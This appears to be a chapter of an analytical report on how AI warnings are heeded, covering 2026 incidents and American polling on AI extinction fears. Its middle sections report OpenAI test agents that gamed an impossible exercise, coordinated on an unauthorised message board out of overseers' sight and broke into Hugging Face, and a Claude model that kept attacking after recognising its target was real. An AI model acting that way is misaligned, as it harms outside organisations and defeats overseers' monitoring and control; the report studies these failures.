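*Concrete Problems* and the 2024 report on AI assistants were very specific, but neither led directly to a rule. Vague warnings are still easy to ignore, and companies' own warnings are often vague. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to examine 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025, but only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports described a particular danger and what the company was doing about it. The most common category of risk was to the company's competitive position. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm that AI had caused.

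Four of the cases compare as follows:

| Warning | Visible victim | Who could act | Cost of the remedy to the firm | First substantial response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied voices in campaign calls | The voters called and the president | FCC, under a 1991 law | Small | 18 days after the calls |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Former staff | OpenAI | Small | Within a week of the news story |
| Dependence on chatbots | Bereaved families | Courts and state legislatures | Large, if people use the product less | About a year after the first suit |
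| Gaming of safety tests | None before July 2026 | Nobody with a clear duty | Unclear | Mostly research |

Responses came quickly where somebody already had the power to act and the remedy was easy to carry out. A visible victim also mattered, partly because a judge can hear a claim only from someone with an injury. Lawsuits over a product therefore nearly always come after its deployment, and a society that relies on them to enforce warnings has chosen to wait until harm occurs. Legislatures and regulators can act earlier, but they often wait too, as they did with the chatbot laws.

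These are only a few cases, and nobody has a complete list of forgotten warnings. A large response also doesn't show that a warning was right. Fears about AI in the 2024 elections came with precise scenarios, famous potential victims and cheap remedies that companies were glad to announce, and they received more official attention that year than teenagers' attachment to chatbots did.

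## Incidents and warnings from inside the companies, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI models that were trying to game a test broke into another company, Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July that it had stopped an intrusion earlier that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI system, which had reached some internal datasets and several credentials.

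Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had left out the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The agents (copies of a model that each work on a task on their own) reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

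OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier, as its technical report of 26 August sets out:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal system. An internal team saw some of this, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it.
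- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared system, staff found that someone had taken control of it. They repaired what they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July another internal alert prompted an investigation. The next day OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.

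### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their exercise was impossible, though neither OpenAI nor the designers of ExploitGym had intended it to be.

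In July OpenAI had said that the models were trying to get the solutions, but METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer they had reached by cheating. As far as METR could tell, the scorer did not check for this. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model involved, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

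OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its drafting choices. The investigation did correct OpenAI's account of the motive, which is some evidence of independence. But it did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which was probably what the public most needed to know. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

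### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records from 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

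The incidents involved three models. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was not. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it realised that the target was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done what they were asked under a false belief. That seems fair for two of the models, but it describes Opus 4.7 poorly. Anthropic also warned against reading a trend into three isolated cases.

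| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | From April |
| Company traced it to its own models | 20 July | 24 July |
| Company notified the victims | 20 July | 27 July, though it had not yet reached one of the three by 30 July |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies publicly disclosed the incidents within a week of learning of them, well inside the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident. But a reporting deadline does little good if nobody is watching the tests, and noticing the incidents took longer than disclosing them. Anthropic's earliest cases were about three months old when it found them, and the two victims it reached had not detected them either.

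Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to the Associated Press report *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). The Decoder reported that METR had by then documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, and that it wanted developers to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst.

### Risk without a release

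Staged release, government tests before launch and the bans that two governors kept out of state law all apply when a company is about to put a model on the market. None of them would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plan to market the prototype. People also could not have learned about the danger by using OpenAI's products. OpenAI believes the safeguards on those products would have caught the agents' behaviour, so customers were using a more restricted system than the one running in the laboratory.

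That makes it hard to say what a debate "before deployment" would have been. In 2016, researchers had publicly warned about models that game their scores. The risk to outsiders began when OpenAI ran the prototype with tools and a weak barrier around it. Before that, nobody outside OpenAI could have debated this model because they did not know it existed.

Forbidding all such testing until the public has discussed each model would not help either, because it would remove evidence that a sensible debate requires. Developers test for hacking skills partly to decide what safeguards the public version needs, and they cannot measure a model's full ability with the safeguards on.

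People can still debate the conditions for a whole class of work in advance, as the Cambridge review board did in 1976 for a planned laboratory. AI developers could likewise face rules on how to isolate a model, who monitors it, when to stop a test, and who pays if it escapes. Residents could discuss most of these rules without seeing company secrets. But Cambridge could rely on construction permits and a state public health law, whereas AI companies needed no comparable permit to train or test a model in 2026. The summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires go to state officials, and residents have no opportunity to discuss them.

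### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

The incidents alarmed people inside the companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI research, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was risky to race towards models that build improved versions of themselves. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.

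Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI did not grasp what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

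Reports soon confused Coxon's posts with the replies to them. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability in the posts that the press quoted. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, in a post quoted by Axios in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Veiga mistakenly credits the 10 per cent figure to Coxon.

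Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", a qualification that the British radio station Gaydio included in its report. He was worried about a later system that an AI had helped build. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

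Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the medians of 5 and 10 per cent in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's covers only ten years and the survey's questions set no such limit, so his estimate is considerably more alarming. It is also his own judgement, and he did not derive it from data that others could check. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, as Veiga quotes it, calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous", and finds that current systems do not yet have the abilities needed to cause one.

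### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million by 10 September. The Associated Press reported that it had reached 100 million people (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), but a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several views.

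Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why so many of those had failed to spread. Axios credits Hubinger with the spread of Coxon's warning. Hubinger is the current head of alignment research, so the company can hardly dismiss him as disgruntled, as it could a former employee. The timing probably helped too, because Coxon resigned less than two weeks after METR and OpenAI had published their reports on a break-in. Jan Leike had no such incident to point to when he left OpenAI in 2024.

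The sceptics had different complaints. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, recalled hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. That prediction failed, which is a reason to discount confident dates from insiders but is little evidence about whether the danger is real. Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had left people anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon did urge other laboratory researchers to "call for different conditions", but most of the people who saw his post had no way to act on it.

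### Amodei's plan to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also thought that agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that if safeguards did not improve, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He did not say how probable he thought this was.

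Amodei's first reason was that models were starting to speed up research inside the companies that made them, across the industry and including at Anthropic. If he was right, internal deployment had become one of the most consequential uses of AI, and outsiders could see it only through what the companies chose to publish.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
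- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step is the most useful for public deliberation, because it would put independent evaluators inside the laboratory during the stage that outsiders cannot see. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. Unlike those supervisors, evaluators invited by a company lack legal powers and depend on its continued goodwill. Amodei therefore wanted governments to require the other companies to take the same step.

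He also defended his industry's refusal to pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of later ones, and that studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good answer to the idea of a pause for research, but the 2023 letter had also asked for regulators, outside audits and rules on liability, which take years to set up and do not depend on how capable the models are. If those had been in place, his second step could have built on them.

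Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for the "necessary public deliberations". His three steps assign work to companies, evaluators and governments. Extra time would help the public only if someone also organised a discussion and had to respond to it.

### The replies

The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) lists Sam Altman among the supporters of a voluntary slowdown. On the day Coxon resigned, however, OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. Neither fact proves bad faith, since Amodei's plan did not involve halting training or technical progress. But nobody had said how fast the companies would have gone without a slowdown, so outsiders could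 not tell whether they were slowing down.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Nolan points out that American securities law would require them to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they publish for investors. Prospective investors thus had a clearer right to be told about the dangers than other people exposed to them.

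On 13 September, President Trump played down the need for his administration to restrain AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new international treaty on AI. China may have been open to Amodei's third step, as its leader, Xi Jinping, had spoken in July of the need to keep AI from evading human control.

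### Monitors, regulators and a lawsuit

The clearest change after July was in how OpenAI monitored its models. In July its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the hacking test. Forlini reports that by late August the company was looking much more closely at the reasoning agents write out as they work, their tool use and their actions. It had also introduced faster ways to detect and stop an unsafe test, and was strengthening the barriers between models under test and the internet.

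METR's August investigation did not assess these measures, so readers of the two reports could not tell how well the measures worked. According to Huamani, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused some of their tests over the summer while they added monitoring and safeguards.

Federal regulators used a law written for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported later that month that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission can investigate whether a company misled its customers, but that power falls well short of deciding whether the company should run a dangerous model in its own laboratory.

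California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's own record will matter to both sides. The company had admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its staff had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June. But according to the technical report, the original controls reflected OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time, and the people responsible for detecting incidents had not realised how significant the agents' messages were.

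If California wins, other developers will have a strong financial reason to secure their tests. The case could affect future models, even though it began only after a break-in. A judge would set the standard by deciding what OpenAI should have foreseen, and residents would have no say in it.

### How much time institutions have

On 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would largely set the pace of AI's effects, although they called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. They took the automation of AI research seriously but did not assume that it must end in superintelligence. One reason for caution was a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They wanted institutional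 reform and considered society's resilience the most neglected defence.

If they are right, the public has more time than Amodei feared to discuss AI's effects on jobs, schools and hospitals, because those effects come only after people adopt the technology and rearrange their work around it. The argument is less reassuring about accidents inside laboratories, which can harm outsiders who haven't adopted the technology, as OpenAI's prototype harmed Hugging Face.

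The events of July also gave some support to their emphasis on resilience. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, partly with AI of its own, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. The organisations that Claude entered were less well prepared, since the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. Better defences would have protected them whether or not any developer slowed down.

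### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies decided to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

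The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause.

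There was a good case for this order. Security researchers usually tell whoever can fix a flaw before telling everyone else, as OpenAI had done in July with the flaw its agents used to escape. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, and a citizens' assembly could not have discussed them safely.

Other questions did not need secrecy, and people could have discussed them beforehand: whether companies should look for such weaknesses at all, who may order them to stop, and how long a government may keep a finding to itself. The last question is delicate for the NSA, which protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. That December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her point also applies to Amodei's plan, which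 would leave the world less prepared if a developer outside the agreement made the same discovery first.

The public had little information about the findings. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance. A hospital administrator could learn from the joint statement that the newer standards were unaffected, but not whether the hospital's existing systems used one of the weakened algorithms.

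## What polls show about public concern, 2022 to 2026

Pollsters have often asked the public about AI, but seldom with the same wording. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-term data are rare because most surveys record opinion at a single moment. Two American poll series on human extinction are partial exceptions. One measures prompted concern, the share of people who say they are worried about a risk when a pollster names it. The other measures unprompted awareness, the share who mention AI when asked an open question about threats.

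### Two ways of asking about extinction

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might end the human race. In April 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's launch and the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov found 46 per cent very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives 43 per cent for that November. The share had fallen to 36 per cent by the end of 2024, according to Nanji, in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and YouGov (2025) found that it rose again the following spring. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports September 2026 figures separately for liberals and conservatives.

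The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI, and the group counts anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or something similar as aware of the risk from AI.

| Date | Prompted concern (YouGov) | Unprompted awareness (Existential Risk Observatory) |
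|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | – | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| April 2024 | – | 15% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | – |
| March 2025 | 37% | – |
| June 2025 | 43% | – |
| December 2025 | – | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | – | 34% |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | – |

Prompted concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. Unprompted awareness did not fall in the part of that period the Observatory covered, and it has since more than doubled. The two can move in different directions because someone who has used AI for a year may be calmer about it but still think of it sooner when a pollster mentions extinction.

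Some of these movements are small enough to be chance. The Observatory's samples have about 300 people, so the first step, from 7 to 12 per cent, means that about 36 people named AI instead of about 21. The standard error of the difference between two such samples is

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.7 points, so the measured rise of 5 points only just exceeds it. If the real counts were 22 and 35, which round to the same percentages, it would not. The next step, from 12 to 15 per cent, is well inside its margin of 5.5 points. The last two steps are larger than their margins, and chance could hardly produce the whole rise of 27 points.

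That calculation treats the participants as a random sample, which they are not. The Observatory recruits them on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys, and they probably spend more time online than most Americans. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result, called the method rough and noted that some people gave contradictory answers. He thought the trend was more informative than any single percentage, which seems right as long as Prolific's users have not changed much since 2022.

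YouGov's samples are larger, but changes between its polls also call for caution. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll. If the March poll was of similar size, the margin on the difference between the two is about 5.7 points, only just below the 6-point rise. The fall from 43 to 36 per cent during 2024 is better supported.

The split between liberals and conservatives is new. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the share had risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, from later that month, found that 53 per cent of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. President Trump's dismissal of extinction fears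 may have kept conservatives' concern from rising, but YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives has only two dates, so it can't show when the gap opened.

### How the question changes the answer

In four other polls between October 2025 and September 2026, the share of Americans worried about extinction ranged from 27 to 73 per cent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports the lowest figure, from a poll for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll for Politico, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll for Yahoo News.

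| Poll | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

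These results conflict less than they seem. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they are concerned, tell Politico the risk is moderate, and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how likely people think a disaster is or how bad they think it would be. The gap between 27 and 53 per cent is harder to explain, because both pollsters asked about likelihood. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than extinction, and The Argument polled registered voters instead of all adults, but neither difference obviously explains the 26-point gap.

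YouGov tested some of these effects in 2023. Its first April poll, of more than 20,000 people, asked about machines overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks" before asking about extinction. Critics suspected that this had frightened respondents. A second poll, of 1,000 people, dropped the question about machine intelligence and moved the one mentioning "profound risks" to the end. It also asked about eight other threats and let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but 46 per cent were concerned, the same share as in the first poll.

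The second poll also asked about other possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, about half about a pandemic or climate change, and a quarter about an alien invasion. AI ranked fifth of nine causes, just ahead of an act of God. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without giving a cause, only 43 per cent were concerned, fewer than for several of the individual causes. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. Naming a threat seems to create some of the concern that polls record.

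In a survey from early 2026, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race. That was close to its figure for AI the previous June. Many of those concerned may have had AI in mind.

Answers about policy depend on the choices offered, and adding a middle option matters more than changing the arguments in the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked three random groups about a six-month pause. One version of the question gave no arguments, one cited the open letter, and one also quoted the letter's critics. Support was 57, 61 and 60 per cent respectively. YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but groups of about 333 people were too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 7 points. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development and continuing, 48 per cent chose a pause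 and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47 per cent preferred. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

The strongest majority in any of these polls supported regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. The question included a drawback, but not one that respondents would notice in their own lives, such as a lost job or a higher bill.

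Sponsors can also affect results through the questions they pay for. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, sponsored Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The survey asked 2,000 adults about AI developed "without proper safeguards". Most people would worry about almost any powerful technology developed that way, so the answers are weak evidence of how they view AI as they expect companies to build it.

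Polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. YouGov draws on people who have volunteered for its panel, and weights their answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and past vote. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, recruits its panel by random sampling of addresses, which reduces the risk that people interested in technology are over-represented. In either case, weighting increases the margin of error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults and reported a margin of 3.5 points, rather than the 2.7 given by the simple formula, because some respondents count for much more than others.

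### Turning points and events

General attitudes to AI have a somewhat different history from fear of extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) have several years of data. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has a shorter series on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
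|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew: the same, under 30 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup: the same, under 30 | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac: more harm in daily life | – | – | – | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |

The biggest jump in concern in Pew's series came between December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and August 2023. Those eight months included GPT-4, the pause letter, Altman's Senate testimony, the extinction statement and a steep rise in news coverage. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of reading warnings about one. The overall share then stayed at about half for three years while the models improved greatly, which is evidence against the idea that each more powerful release makes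 people more worried.

In YouGov's polls, prompted concern about extinction fell during 2024 to a low point at the end of the year, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees had published their letter that June and Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI in October. The dip was probably real, because Gallup asked a different question of different people and its figures also dipped and recovered over roughly the same period. Perhaps people had expected something dramatic in 2023 and relaxed when it did not come, but none of these pollsters tested that.

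Concern about AI in daily life rose most among young adults. In 2023 Pew found adults under 30 less concerned about it than older adults, although YouGov found them twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to worry about AI ending humanity. By June 2026 a majority of under-30s were more concerned than excited. Expected job losses are one likely reason. According to Pew, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years.

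The incidents of summer 2026 and the warnings that September came too late to explain much of this. The largest change in answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life occurred between April 2025 and March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the September figure was slightly lower than the March one. However, a question about daily life may be a poor way to detect alarm over extinction. Quinnipiac's question about human survival is better for this, but the 73 per cent figure shows a change only when compared with an earlier result for the same question.

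SmarterArticles attributes a rise in the poll numbers to the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, citing 63 per cent in a Politico poll after 53 per cent in a Yahoo poll. Different companies ran the two polls eleven months apart and asked different questions, so the ten-point difference could come from the wording, the sample, or anything that happened in between.

The Observatory published its 34 per cent figure by the middle of August, before Coxon resigned. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" raised awareness. This is plausible and consistent with the size of the increase since December 2025. But there were eight months of other news between the two surveys, and the Observatory did not ask people what had brought AI to mind.

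Interviewing the same people before and after an event would give better evidence. Annenberg comes close, having interviewed 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and 1,241 of them again that summer. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. Those interviews could be a baseline for measuring the announcement's effect if Annenberg asks the same questions again. Even then, interviewers would have to find out who had heard the news, because people who follow such stories may differ from those who don't.

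### Why concern brings little pressure

On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest yet about AI safety. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence that September, five days before Coxon resigned. No mass campaign had forced the bill on Congress.

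Jain's poll suggests the most straightforward explanation, which is that politicians lose few votes by ignoring people who think extinction likely but don't treat AI as a priority. In the poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without putting AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both.

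Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in the United States and four European countries. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each country, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They cite research showing that officials and organised interests largely decide an issue when few voters care strongly about it. SmarterArticles adds that AI was absent from the sixteen worries in a Gallup survey of March 2026, but that is weaker evidence because respondents could choose only from Gallup's list.

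Voters who are concerned about AI have no obvious party to support. In an NBC News poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, 57 per cent thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, but voters did not trust either party to deal with it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities in every political group thought the government had done too little about AI. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives could change this by giving Democrats a reason to campaign on the subject. It could also drive away conservatives who now share the concern. Politico found that 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk.

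Using AI does not seem to remove the fear of it, which weakens another suggestion, that people like the technology too much to oppose it. People can use a product and still want the government to regulate it, as most drivers do with cars. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. But in April 2023, 63 per cent of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never did. Britain looks similar. Half of Britons used AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. Yet YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the warnings of September 2026, and in October *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five were not fans of the AI giants.

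Trippenbach and colleagues place more weight on the message. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using a pool of eighteen short statements about AI. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four statements and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Forcing a choice prevents respondents from calling everything important, a common problem with ratings. Averaged by theme, statements about jobs came first, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk came last of the six themes, and ranked fourth even among the youngest adults, who were the most receptive to it.

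Google search data seem consistent with the polls. Trippenbach and colleagues report that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" after the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit, and that searches rose only in August 2025, with news of teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

Their method ranks messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people. It also records what people expect to do, which is often more than they actually do. Each theme had only three statements, and the low score for mental health was largely due to one about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality. Their focus groups complicate the case for messages about jobs, because participants seldom saw a threat to their work as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain. The four researchers work for organisations that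 do advocacy or communications, and had a practical interest in finding a message that works.

The local votes that Americans have since cast against data centres, in November 2026, were mostly about bills, water and pollution. They give some support to the view that concrete harms get people to act. But a campaign about electricity bills can stop a data centre, and a campaign about children can win age limits for chatbots, without leading naturally to rules on how a laboratory should isolate a dangerous model. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will make AI important enough for voters to demand wider controls, but their experiment did not test whether this happens.

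Campaigners who prefer the extinction message could reply that a one-sentence statement is a poor test of it, and that people need time with the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* offers a little evidence on this. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

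The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed their estimates most, with nine of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject raising theirs and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

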